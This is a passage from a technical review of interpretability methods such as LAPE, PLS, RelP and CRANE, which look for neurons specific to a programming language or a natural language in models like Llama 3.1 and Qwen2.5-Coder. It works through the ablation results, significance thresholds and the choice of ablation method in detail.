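The two models' perplexities are also hard to compare directly, a problem Kotti and colleagues note for models in general. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and CodeLlama one of about 32,000, so they divide the same file into different pieces. Rozière and colleagues report a test loss of 0.407 for the 7B CodeLlama model before its final training stage, which corresponds to a perplexity of only about 1.5. Starting so low would shrink every increase measured on code and make English stand out, since prose is usually harder to predict. But this can't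 explain the whole contrast. Perplexity on Go rose by 1.00 in Llama 3.1 and 0.09 in CodeLlama. If the proportional damage were the same, Llama 3.1 would have to start with about eleven times CodeLlama's perplexity on Go, which is implausible for a model trained on so much code.

A better test of the training-history explanation would compare CodeLlama with Llama 2 7B, which has the same architecture and almost the same vocabulary. If LAPE found effective neurons in Llama 2 but not in CodeLlama, the extra training would be the likely cause. Rozière and colleagues also made a Python version of CodeLlama by training it on a further 100 billion tokens, 75% of them Python. Running LAPE on that version would show whether concentrating on one language makes the neurons for that language more distinct.

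### Selected neurons and exclusive neurons lie at different depths

Both models have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Kargaran and colleagues found most of the selected neurons in layers 0 to 4, with a second group in layers 18 to 22. The exclusive neurons, those assigned to a single programming language, were mainly in layers 29 to 31. They used sets of 1,400 neurons per language for these counts and report a similar distribution with other set sizes.

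Selected neurons and exclusive neurons, those selected for only one language, can be distributed differently across layers because LAPE allows languages to share a neuron. Suppose the bottom five layers contain 1,000 selected neurons, of which 50 are exclusive, and the top three contain 300, of which 200 are exclusive. Most selected neurons are then near the bottom and most exclusive ones near the top, even though LAPE selected both groups by the same rule.

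The pattern may arise because layers at different depths do different work. Early layers have combined little information from the surrounding code, so a neuron there that fires on more than half of a language's tokens is probably responding to a broad feature that several languages share, such as dense punctuation. The last layers determine the next token, which can differ even between similar languages. For example, a loop over a list starts with `foreach` in C# but `for` in Java.

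The language-specific neurons that Gurgurov and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 for natural languages were mostly in the second half of the network, whereas those for programming languages were concentrated in the early layers. Where these neurons appear therefore seems to depend on the languages as well as on the model.

Llama 3.1 had more exclusive neurons in its top layers than CodeLlama did. Kargaran and colleagues use this to explain why ablation worked better in Llama 3.1, since removing neurons that serve only one language should leave the others largely intact. This is reasonable, but it rests on a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways. In their ablations, they removed each language's whole set, including shared neurons and neurons from every depth. Removing only the exclusive neurons, or only those in layers 29 to 31, would have tested the explanation directly. "Exclusive"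 here means exclusive among programming languages, so a neuron assigned to both Go and English would still count.

### What perplexity can say about working code

When researchers measure perplexity on GitHub files, they always give the model the correct preceding code, which it may not have when it writes a program itself. Even so, Kotti and colleagues cite several studies in which models with lower perplexity did better on practical tasks, including program synthesis. A large rise in perplexity after ablation is good evidence that the model has lost something it relied on to predict that kind of file.

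A small rise in perplexity is harder to interpret, because perplexity averages over every token and a single wrong one can break a program. Suppose ablation leaves a model's predictions for a 100-token function unchanged, except that it now splits the probability evenly between the correct `<=` and the incorrect `<`. The average loss rises by about 0.007, which raises a perplexity of 2 to 2.01. If the model then writes the function itself, half its attempts will be wrong. Conversely, a model that comes to prefer `i += 1` to `i++` will have a higher perplexity on files that use `i++`, but its loops will run just as well.

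Results from Rozière and colleagues show that models with almost the same test loss can solve different shares of problems. They trained versions of CodeLlama with and without the task of filling in gaps in the middle of a file. For the 13B model, test loss was 0.373 with this task and 0.372 without it, but the share of HumanEval problems solved within 100 attempts was 54.6% with it and 57.9% without.

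The models had probably seen many of the test files during training. CodeParrot collected its files in March 2022 and provides no separate test set, and Meta trained both models later, partly on public code. Kargaran and colleagues don't describe any step to exclude files the models had seen. On those files, part of the increase in perplexity could reflect damage to the model's memory of them, which would be little evidence of a change in its ability to write new Go or PHP. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem for natural languages by measuring perplexity only on Wikipedia text from after September 2022.

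When Yin and colleagues removed LAPE's JavaScript neurons from Llama 3.1 8B and ran the code it generated, pass@3 on JavaScript problems rose from 40.9% to 47.1%. Kargaran and colleagues found a rise in JavaScript perplexity, but given this result, that rise is weak evidence that the model would write worse JavaScript. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Yin and colleagues compared five languages instead of twelve and removed a different set of neurons.

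## Scoring neurons by their effect on the loss

A neuron can fire often on a language without changing what the model predicts, and this can't be detected from firing rates alone. In work presented at the software engineering conference FSE in 2026, Yin and colleagues therefore built a score that also uses the gradient of the loss.

### The case against LAPE on code

They first applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B with C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript, then switched off each language's neurons. Switching off the Java neurons raised pass@3 on Java from 49.4% to 51.5%. Switching off the Python neurons lowered pass@3 on Python from 46.3% to 42.8%, but lowered it much more on JavaScript, from 40.9% to 26.0%.

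The scores reported after removing a single language's LAPE neurons call for some caution because none of them corresponds to a whole number of the 164 problems, as pass@3 should with three solutions per problem. The Java result, for example, would be 84.5 problems. The drop in JavaScript is too large for rounding to explain, but the small changes could mean very little.

Yin and colleagues blame the overlap between programming languages, arguing that entropy may class a neuron for a common construct, such as a `for` loop, as language-independent. This may not be a mistake, since a neuron that detects loops in every language is language-independent. Entropy is misleading if the neuron fires in every language but the model relies on it mainly in one. Yin and colleagues also cite Kargaran and colleagues on the difficulty of isolating neurons for closely related languages, although that study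 found effective neurons for most languages in Llama 3.1.

### From switching off to a gradient

The direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to set it to zero and see how much the loss changes. Doing this for every feed-forward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take 458,752 separate runs. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues faced the same problem in removing unneeded units from image-recognition networks, so in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) they estimated the change in loss instead.

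Let ℒ(a) be the loss as a function of one neuron's activation a, with the input fixed. Close to the current activation, this curve is nearly a straight line with slope g, the gradient. Following the line down to zero gives

ℒ(0) ≈ ℒ(a) − a · g

Switching the neuron off therefore changes the loss by about −a · g. If a is 0.5 and g is −0.2, the loss rises by about 0.1, so the neuron was reducing the loss. If g is +0.2 instead, the loss falls by about 0.1, so the neuron was increasing it. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradient for every neuron.

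The estimate omits the curvature of the loss, which contributes ½a²ℒ″(ξ), where ℒ″ is the second derivative and ξ lies somewhere between 0 and a. Molchanov and colleagues dropped this term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, but it can be large in a language model. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens that would have equal logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), except that one neuron adds 5 to the correct token's logit. The loss is then only 0.007 and the curve is almost flat, so the estimate predicts that switching the neuron off will raise the loss by 0.03. The actual rise is 0.69, about twenty times as much.

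The gradient is tiny wherever the model is already confident, and much of a program's syntax is easy to predict. A gradient-based score may therefore undervalue the neurons that make a model confident about a semicolon or a closing bracket. The score is also computed for one neuron at a time, so it can miss two neurons that do the same job, because the model needs only one of them.

### The PLS score and the missing sign

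Yin and colleagues define the Programming Language Specialization (PLS) score of neuron n for language k as

PLS(n, k) = average over code samples s in language k of |aₙ(s)| · |∂ℒ(s)/∂aₙ(s)|

Here ℒ(s) is the loss on sample s. The formula has one activation per sample, but a neuron has one per token, and the paper does not explain how to combine the per-token activations.

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Neuron-level Plasticity Control* (2019) had already used the same average of this product to decide which neurons to protect while a network learns a new task. Yin and colleagues added the comparison across programming languages.

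Because PLS takes absolute values, its score doesn't show whether a neuron helps or hurts the model's predictions. Suppose switching off one neuron has an estimated effect of raising the loss by 0.1 on every Go sample, a second lowers it by 0.1 on every sample, and a third raises it by 0.1 on half the samples and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest. All three have a PLS score of 0.1, but only the first consistently helps the model predict Go.

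Molchanov and colleagues ignored the sign because training pushes gradients towards zero on average, so positive and negative effects tend to cancel, while the average size still shows how sensitive the loss is to a unit. They got better accuracy by pruning on absolute values than on signed ones. But they were looking for units they could safely remove, so a large effect in either direction was a reason to keep a unit. To find neurons that support Go, we also need to know the direction of the effect.

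### How the selection works

Yin and colleagues first keep a neuron as a candidate if its PLS score exceeds a minimum in at least one language. They then require its highest score to be at least 1.5 times its second highest. Finally, they rank neurons by their highest score, keep the top 1%, and assign each to the language in which it scores highest.

The paper doesn't give the minimum or the group from which the 1% is taken. The language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 8B total 9,417, or 0.69% of the units counted, so they can't simply be the top 1% of all units. Yin and colleagues may have taken the top 1% first and then discarded those that failed the 1.5 test.

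Unlike LAPE, this rule never assigns a neuron to two languages. A neuron that matters equally to Java and C++ fails, however little it matters elsewhere. But a neuron can count as exclusive to Go even if it matters two thirds as much to each of the other four languages. The invented neurons below show how the two methods can disagree. The example assumes a firing-rate threshold of 0.554, a minimum PLS score of 0.01, and that every neuron passing the first two steps scores high enough to make the final ranking. It also assumes that each neuron behaves the same way in all four languages other than Go.

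| Neuron | Firing rate, Go | Firing rate, others | Entropy (maximum 1.61) | PLS, Go | PLS, others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle Go | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 | 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 | passes LAPE, fails PLS |
| Shared bracket | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.61 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | fails LAPE, passes PLS |
| Slight Go | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.61 | 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 | 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 | fails LAPE, passes PLS |

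The idle neuron responds clearly to Go, but the loss hardly depends on it. The bracket neuron fires equally often in every language, but the model's predictions are five times as sensitive to it in Go. PLS has a real advantage for neurons of this kind. The third neuron only just meets the 1.5 requirement. Converting its PLS scores into shares and calculating their entropy, as LAPE does with firing rates, gives 1.59, almost the maximum.

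### Why Python gets more neurons than Go

Yin and colleagues applied PLS to Llama 3.1 8B and to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger code model from Alibaba. The table also includes their LAPE counts for Llama.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE | Llama 3.1 8B, PLS | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,549 | 2,290 | 1,931 |
| Java | 1,693 | 1,008 | 1,809 |
| Python | 2,752 | 4,656 | 9,400 |
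| Go | 1,260 | 315 | 6,110 |
| JavaScript | 1,994 | 1,148 | 1,463 |

In Llama, PLS selects almost fifteen times as many neurons for Python as for Go, while LAPE selects only about twice as many. Most of the imbalance therefore seems to come from the scoring method. Yin and colleagues attribute it to the use of raw activations and gradients, which gives more high-scoring neurons to languages that activate the model more strongly. Go has the second-largest set in Qwen, so the imbalance isn't a fixed property of the languages.

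A difference in scale affects both the 1.5 test and the final ranking. Suppose every PLS score on Python is 1.6 times as high as it would be on an equal scale. A neuron that matters equally to Python and Go, and should score 0.02 on each, scores 0.032 on Python and passes as a Python neuron. A neuron that matters 1.5 times as much to Go as to Python scores 0.03 on Go and 0.032 on Python, so it fails to qualify as a Go neuron. To qualify, it would have to matter 2.4 times as much to Go as to Python.

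Sample length could also create such a difference. The loss is a sum over tokens, and a neuron's activation on an early token can affect the predictions for every later one, so longer samples will tend to produce larger gradients. Dividing each language's scores by their average before comparing languages would remove much of the problem. Molchanov and colleagues made a similar correction for layers, because raw scores also vary with depth. Yin and colleagues don't describe a correction for languages or layers.

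The counts are therefore a poor measure of how much of the model is used for each language. Even a small set of neurons can be important, since switching off Llama's 315 Go neurons cut pass@3 on Go from 34.8% to 4.3%.

### What Yin and colleagues count as a neuron

The percentages Yin and colleagues report imply that Llama 3.1 8B has three times as many units as feed-forward neurons. For Qwen, they imply about 4.6 million units, but the model has about 1.8 million feed-forward neurons.

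The paper does not define a unit exactly, but the likeliest reading is still that every output of every weight matrix counts as one. Each Llama 3.1 8B layer has these:

| Weight matrix | Outputs per layer |
|---|---|
| Attention: query | 4,096 |
| Attention: key | 1,024 |
| Attention: value | 1,024 |
| Attention: output | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward: gate | 14,336 |
| Feed-forward: linear input | 14,336 |
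| Feed-forward: output | 4,096 |
| Total | 43,008 |

Over 32 layers, this comes to about 0.5% more than the percentages imply. The same method gives exactly the 1,359,872 units that Kojima and colleagues counted in Llama 2 7B. This reading also fits how Yin and colleagues explain their fine-tuning method, where they describe linear layers, including the gate matrix, as "hosting" specialised neurons.

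If it is right, attention accounts for less than a quarter of the units, and the feed-forward block contributes far more units per layer than its 14,336 neurons. Each neuron is counted twice, once through its gate and once through its linear input. Because the block multiplies the two, activation times gradient is the same for the gate's value after Swish and for the linear input. The score computed from the gate's value before Swish is still similar if that value is positive. A set of 4,656 Python units could therefore contain many pairs of units that each come from a single neuron.

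Each of the 4,096 feed-forward outputs is one entry of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, and it combines contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared outputs with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by looking for the smallest set of each that could reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. This took about 100 times as many outputs as neurons. Effects concentrated in a few neurons evidently spread over many outputs, so a count that mixes neurons and outputs is hard to interpret.

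### A signed score for output language

Arora and colleagues, at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, also multiply activation by gradient, but they keep the sign and score only feed-forward neurons. They measure the effect on logits rather than on the loss. This avoids one weakness of PLS, because the gradient of a logit does not vanish when the model becomes confident. In the earlier two-token example, the neuron's contribution to the correct token's logit would be 5, no matter how small the loss was.

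Their method, RelP, also changes how the gradient is calculated. For each input, it holds nonlinear parts of the model fixed, so that Swish, for example, becomes multiplication by a constant. It also halves the gradient where the gate is multiplied by the linear input, because the block's contribution would otherwise be counted twice. About 200 neurons chosen by this score were enough to reproduce the choice of verb almost perfectly, with all the others held at their average values.

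To find neurons for output language, they asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine natural languages. For each of the 54 prompts, they added up the five highest logits for the next token and kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. They then tested how well each neuron's contribution separated one language from the other eight, using AUROC, the probability that a random prompt in the target language has a higher contribution than a random prompt in another language. Of these neurons, they kept those with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

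Hundreds of neurons passed, with a large peak in the final layers. One neuron in the last layer accounted for 24% of the total on Hindi prompts and almost none of it on other prompts. The strongest neuron for Arabic accounted for 9%, and the strongest for Spanish only 1.5%. The study found no single neuron that controlled the output language.

Of the 20 English neurons they list, 10 lowered the total on English prompts, including the one with the largest effect. PLS would put neurons with opposite effects in the same set. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, reports that neurons that respond to similar inputs often push the output in opposite directions. It groups neurons by both input and effect to avoid combining those that would cancel out.

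The weakness of this test is that all the prompts in a language share a template. The automatically generated description of one first-layer English neuron refers to the word "Answer", which appears in every English prompt. A German neuron responds to "Ant", presumably from *Antwort*, the German word for "answer". Both neurons perfectly separated their language from the other eight. Arora and colleagues did not test programming languages, but the same problem could occur with them. Most Go files contain the keyword `func`, which C++, Java, Python and JavaScript do not use, so a neuron that detects only that word could look like a Go neuron.

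## Switching the neurons off

A high PLS score predicts that the model needs a neuron for one language. Yin and colleagues tested this prediction by setting the selected neurons to zero and having the model write programs. Both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B then solved far fewer problems in the target language, and the drops are too large to be chance. The experiment is weaker evidence that PLS is a better method than LAPE, and even weaker evidence that the selected neurons do nothing else.

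### Results in the target languages

The test uses HumanEval-X, a set of 164 problems that Zheng and colleagues put into five programming languages. The model receives a function's declaration and a description of what the function should do, then writes the body. Yin and colleagues ablated the selected units by setting each one to zero as soon as the model computed it during generation. The model writes three solutions per problem in each language, so each ablation requires 2,460 programs.

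The table gives pass@3 in the language whose units were removed. Each random set has as many units as the PLS set beside it. The LAPE sets differ in size and exist only for Llama.

| Target language | Llama, intact | Llama, PLS set removed | Llama, random set removed | Llama, LAPE set removed | Qwen, intact | Qwen, PLS set removed | Qwen, random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.6% | 6.7% | 31.1% | 45.9% | 79.3% | 40.2% | 73.2% |
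| Java | 49.4% | 27.4% | 51.2% | 51.5% | 76.8% | 40.2% | 72.0% |
| Python | 46.3% | 7.9% | 37.8% | 42.8% | 76.8% | 43.9% | 54.9% |
| Go | 34.8% | 4.3% | 32.9% | 33.9% | 71.3% | 4.3% | 58.0% |
| JavaScript | 40.9% | 23.2% | 40.2% | 47.1% | 98.2% | 79.9% | 94.5% |

Without its 315 Go units, Llama solved 7 Go problems instead of 57. Python fell from 76 problems to 13 and C++ from 78 to 11, while Java and JavaScript kept more than half of theirs. Qwen also dropped to 7 problems in Go, from 117, but it still solved 131 in JavaScript. (Its intact JavaScript score is odd. The problems are the same in every language, yet the model solved 98% of them in JavaScript and 77% in Python, so something about the JavaScript tests may have made them easier for it to pass.)

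Switching off the neurons that LAPE selected for a language had little effect on the model's performance in that language. Compared with the intact model, performance fell by 7.7% in Python and 3.6% in C++, and rose by 4.3% in Java. Yin and colleagues conclude that measures based on correlation, such as LAPE, are "insufficient for this task".

Pass@3 doesn't show why a program failed. Go's compiler rejects a program that declares a variable with `total = 0`, as Python does, instead of `total := 0`, and it also rejects unused variables and imports. A model that could still solve the problem but had begun to mix in another language's syntax would therefore score close to zero. Similarly, Llama 2 answered partly in English when its Chinese neurons were switched off. Sorting the failed programs into those that didn't compile and those that ran but gave wrong answers would show how much of the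 loss comes from syntax.

### How large a difference has to be

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the original HumanEval, which also has 164 problems, as a worked example. If a model solves a share p of N problems, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

With p = 0.5 and N = 164, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points. For a difference between two scores it is √2 times as large, so the difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the two models problem by problem typically lowers this threshold to about 8 points. Also averaging over many solutions per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

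All ten PLS sets pass the strictest of these thresholds, since the smallest fall in a target language is 17.7 points. None of the five LAPE sets passes even the 8-point threshold. The changes are therefore too small to show that removing LAPE's neurons helps in Java, where the score rose, or that the model needs them for Python, where it fell. With an uncertainty of 8 points either way, the true effect on Python could be anything from a fall of nearly 12 points to a small rise.

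The largest LAPE change, a 6.2-point rise in JavaScript, may be due to a low baseline score. Llama's JavaScript score rose in four of the five LAPE removals, including those of the C++, Java and Go sets. The intact model likely scored low by chance in its three attempts at each problem, which would make every later score look like an improvement.

A problem-by-problem comparison could settle some of the smaller differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this comparison where practical, because two models usually agree to some extent on which questions are easy. An intact model and its ablated copy should agree more than most. LAPE's effect on Python is about six problems. If the ablated model lost six problems and gained none, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.03. If it lost 30 and gained 24, the net loss would be the same, but chance could easily explain it. Yin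 and colleagues report only the totals, which can't distinguish these cases.

### Why the random sets did so much damage

Removing 2,290 random units from Llama, the same number as in the C++ set and only 0.17% of the total, lowered its C++ score by 34.6%, from 78 problems to 51. Averaged over the five languages, removing these units lowered the score by 12 points, while removing 4,656 random units, the same number as in the Python set, lowered it by only 7.

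The damage evidently depends heavily on which units are drawn. Yin and colleagues give one score for each random set, apparently from a single draw, so the spread between draws is unknown. This uncertainty matters most for Python in Qwen, where removing the PLS set lowered the score by 33 points and removing 9,400 random units lowered it by 22. The 11-point difference is barely significant even before accounting for variation between draws. In the other nine cases, removing the PLS set lowered the target language's score by at least 14 points more than removing the random set did.

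Other work has found random removal much less harmful. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), switching off neurons linked to grammar changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time, while switching off the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it only about 3.6% of the time. Each set had 5,228 feed-forward neurons, or 1.1% of the model's 458,752. This measure is not directly comparable with one based on whole programs, because a program requires many predictions in a row. If each token had an independent 3.6% chance of a harmful change, a 50-token function would avoid harmful changes only 16% of the time.

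The kind of unit probably matters too. If Yin and colleagues counted every output of every weight matrix, as their percentages suggest, then about a fifth of any random set (about 440 units in a set of 2,290) consists of outputs from whole attention or feed-forward blocks. Zeroing one of these removes the combined contribution of thousands of neurons, or of all the layer's attention heads, to one entry of the residual stream. If a few of these entries matter much more than the others, this would explain both why zeroing random sets does so much harm on average and why the harm varies from set to set.

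It would also explain why removing LAPE's 2,549 C++ units left Llama's average over the five languages almost unchanged, at 43.6% compared with 43.8%, whereas removing the random set of 2,290 lowered it to 31.8%. LAPE's units mattered less to the model than randomly chosen ones because LAPE selects neurons that are silent most of the time in most languages, while a random draw includes units that the model uses constantly.

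A better control would match the selected set in more than size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, draw random controls from outside the selected set and keep the same mix of component types. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* matches the number of neurons in every layer and repeats the draw three times. If PLS tends to select outputs of whole blocks, or units in a few critical layers, only such a control can separate the effect of language from that of location.

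### Is the comparison with LAPE fair?

Differences in set size don't explain why PLS did better. Its sets were smaller than LAPE's for every language except Python. The PLS set for Python was 1.7 times as large, which could account for a little of the gap, but hardly for a fall of 38 points with PLS compared with fewer than 4 with LAPE.

Differences in the kind of unit may explain more. Tang and colleagues defined LAPE only for the gates of feed-forward neurons. If Yin and colleagues kept to that definition, their comparison varied the kind of unit as well as the score. Applying LAPE to every unit would not have made the sets alike. Most of the added units have no Swish function, so they may be positive about half the time in every language, like the product of the gate and the linear input, and LAPE would then not select them. PLS has no such bias. It would be fairer to compute both scores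 on feed-forward neurons alone and remove the same number of neurons for each score.

The test also favors PLS. PLS ranks units by their estimated effect on the loss, which LAPE does not use, and the test measures output that depends on the same predictions as the loss. One would therefore expect PLS to do better here, much as LAPE would do better if the test were to find neurons that fire mostly on Go.

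Even so, PLS could have failed this test, because it scores units one at a time on existing code, using a linear estimate that ignores whether the effect is good or bad. The test removes hundreds or thousands of units together and has the model write new code. Removing the units PLS chose did so much damage that it is good evidence the model needs at least some of them. LAPE's poor result shows that Llama can write short programs about as well without the neurons LAPE selected, though those neurons may still respond mainly to one language.

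### Zero or an average value

Setting a neuron to zero removes everything it adds to the residual stream, including any constant part. Suppose a neuron scales its output vector by a number between 1.9 and 2.1, whatever the language. It carries almost no information about the text, but later layers have learned to work with a residual stream that contains about twice that vector. Zeroing the neuron removes this contribution on every token, and the model may well perform worse. Fixing the neuron at its average of 2 would change almost nothing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a value with its average deletes the information that varies across the texts used for the average and preserves what is constant.

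The straight-line estimate behind PLS also assumes zeroing. For an activation a, a gradient g and any replacement value m, it becomes

ℒ(m) − ℒ(a) ≈ (m − a) · g

When m = 0, the size of the change is |a| · |g|, the product that PLS averages. When m is the neuron's average activation ā, the size of the change is |a − ā| · |g|. For the neuron above, a gradient of 0.1 gives about 0.2 in the first case and at most 0.01 in the second. If the gradient happens to be larger on Go than on other languages, PLS could class this neuron as a Go neuron, and zeroing it could well hurt performance on Go most. Both measurements would be correct, even though the neuron would be doing the same thing in every language.

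Yin and colleagues used only zeroing, so it isn't known how many of the PLS units are like this. Results from other tasks suggest that the main findings would hold under a different method. Li and Subramani found the feed-forward neurons that mattered most for each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five small models. They compared the effects of zeroing these neurons with those of setting them to average values. Across pairs of tasks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they had chosen the neurons. The neurons were about equally important under both methods and somewhat more specific to their task under averages. For whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the correlation was 0.97.

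Zeroing neurons can do less damage than replacing their activations with averages. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found it significantly less damaging in image-recognition networks. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports an extreme case for natural languages in Llama 3.1 8B. Zeroing the 188 English neurons selected by its overlap method raised the loss on English by 0.01 nats per token, while replacing their activations with averages from other languages raised it by 1.47. The paper's explanation is that these neurons are already close to zero on English text, averaging 0.05, but average 0.69 on other languages. Zeroing therefore barely changes them, while the replacement inserts a value typical of a foreign language.

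That explanation doesn't cover Spanish. The Spanish neurons average −0.01 on the other languages, so the two replacement values should be nearly the same. Yet zeroing raised the loss on Spanish by 0.17, while using the averages raised it by 1.84. Individual neurons may differ more than their average suggests, but the paper does not discuss the discrepancy. For the neurons selected by LAPE, the choice of replacement mattered much less, except in Vietnamese, where using the averages did more than twice as much damage as zeroing.

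Both methods can also put the model into a state that never occurred in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) warns that the measured importance may then reflect how the model behaves on impossible inputs. Zeroing 4,656 units at once is likely to produce such a state. Scores in other languages are a partial safeguard, because a model that had broken down would fail in every language, and Llama without its Go units solved the same number of Java problems as before. The safeguard is only partial because zeroing units that are strongly active only on Go code will disturb the model only on Go code. In that case, the result still shows that the units respond selectively to Go, but the failures on Go problems are weaker evidence of what the units contributed.

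### CRANE and a score for selective damage

CRANE, Le and Li's method for natural languages, also tests neurons by zeroing them. Its formula measures how selective the damage is, and can be used to compare methods and quantify the results for code.

CRANE chooses its neurons by layer-wise relevance propagation. This starts from the score the model gives to its prediction and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the units in each layer according to what they contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so if the score is 10 and a neuron receives 2, the method credits that neuron with a fifth of the prediction. Le and Li add up each neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text, which gives one number per text, and so a distribution of numbers for each language. They then compute the kurtosis of that distribution:

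kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's relevance on a text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close together and a few lie far away. After adjusting the values within each layer, Le and Li look for neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others.

Kurtosis is a curious choice for a method meant to find necessary neurons, because it favors occasional large contributions and can miss steady ones. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one Vietnamese text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. A neuron that contributes to every Vietnamese text, with its relevance varying slightly around 1 in a bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3, the same as a neuron that varies in the same way around 0. Le and Li acknowledge that other statistics might work as well, and they treat the selected neurons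 only as candidates to be confirmed by zeroing.

The formula for selective damage is called LangSpec-F1. Let Δ be the fall in the target language's score, Δ′ the largest fall in any other language, and S the target language's original score, with any rise counted as a fall of zero. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

precision = Δ / (Δ + Δ′)

recall = Δ / S

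LangSpec-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is high when the damage is confined to the target language, and recall is high when the model loses most of its score in that language. For CRANE's Vietnamese neurons in Llama 2 7B, Δ is 14.9 points, Δ′ (measured in English) is 10.6 and S is 37.2. Precision is therefore 0.58, recall is 0.40 and LangSpec-F1 is 0.47. The table gives Le and Li's scores for all three languages on multiple-choice tests.

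| Target language | LAPE | CRANE | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Vietnamese | 0.000 | 0.475 | 0.060 |
| Chinese | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.153 |

CRANE clearly beats LAPE for English and Vietnamese. For Chinese it scores below the random neurons, because zeroing the neurons it selected lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points in Chinese but by 3.8 in Vietnamese. Its English neurons are also less selective than their score suggests. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by 11.0 points in English and 9.1 in Vietnamese, and since Vietnamese started lower, it lost a slightly larger share of its accuracy. In the chat version of the model, zeroing the same neurons lowered the marks for open-ended answers from 8.0 to 5.9 out of 10 in English and from 7.0 to 3.2 in Vietnamese.

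The ranking of languages also changes with the test. When the base model was given open-ended questions, CRANE's Chinese neurons scored 0.46, compared with 0.14 for random neurons, while its Vietnamese neurons scored only 0.13. Another language model graded the answers, and the intact model's Vietnamese answers averaged only 1.9 on a scale that starts at 1, so they had little room to get worse.

Despite LAPE's scores near zero, the neurons it selects do affect at least one model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that zeroing them in that model raised the loss by 1.72 nats per token in Japanese and 0.41 in Vietnamese. Replacing their activations with an average from the other languages lowered accuracy in the target language by 2.8 points on a reading test and 7.0 points on school mathematics, averaged over the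 languages tested. Accuracy in the other languages fell by less than a point.

### Applying the score to code

Yin and colleagues didn't use LangSpec-F1, but it can be calculated from their pass@3 scores. Switching off Llama's Go units lowers the Go score by 30.5 points, from 34.8. The largest drop in another language is 9.2 points, in C++. This gives a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.88 and a LangSpec-F1 of 0.82. The table shows the same calculation for four of the languages.

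| Target language | Llama, PLS | Llama, random | Llama, LAPE | Qwen, PLS | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Java | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Python | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Go | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.28 |

PLS scores well above the random sets in every case, with the smallest margin for Python in Qwen. These figures look better than CRANE's, but the highest possible score differs between the tests. On a test with four answers to each question, a model that has lost all its Vietnamese should still get about 25% by guessing. The model starts at 37.2%, so a set of neurons would score only 0.49 even if switching it off reduced Vietnamese to guesswork and harmed nothing else. Pass@3 can fall to zero, so the highest possible score on code is 1.

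The random set for C++ reaches 0.41 without any selection by language, which suggests that the formula gives too much credit for damage of any kind. If removing a set of neurons harms the target language and one other language equally, precision is 0.5, and if the target's score also falls to zero, LangSpec-F1 is 0.67. Yin and colleagues found a set of universal neurons whose removal left Llama unable to solve any problem in any of the five languages. Treated as a Python set, these neurons would score 0.65, almost the same as the 0.66 for the PLS Python units.

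Precision alone separates the universal set (0.48) from the Python units (0.55) a little better, but it also shows how unselective the Python units are. Removing them lowered JavaScript performance by 31.7 points, compared with 38.4 for Python. The other PLS sets in the table for Llama have a precision of 0.70 for C++, 0.77 for Go and 0.84 for Java. Removing the Java units caused the most concentrated damage, but Java has the lowest LangSpec-F1 of the four because the model could still solve 45 Java problems.

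## Neurons that serve every programming language

Besides the neurons specific to one language, Yin and colleagues identified a set they call language-agnostic, which they describe as having "high activation across all languages" without giving a threshold. They list the set under PLS, their score of activation times gradient, so it may consist of neurons that scored highly in all five languages. When they zeroed these neurons, neither model solved any problems.

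| Units removed | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 47.6% | 49.4% | 46.3% | 34.8% | 40.9% |
| Llama, universal set (12,087) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, random set (12,087) | 14.6% | 16.5% | 21.3% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
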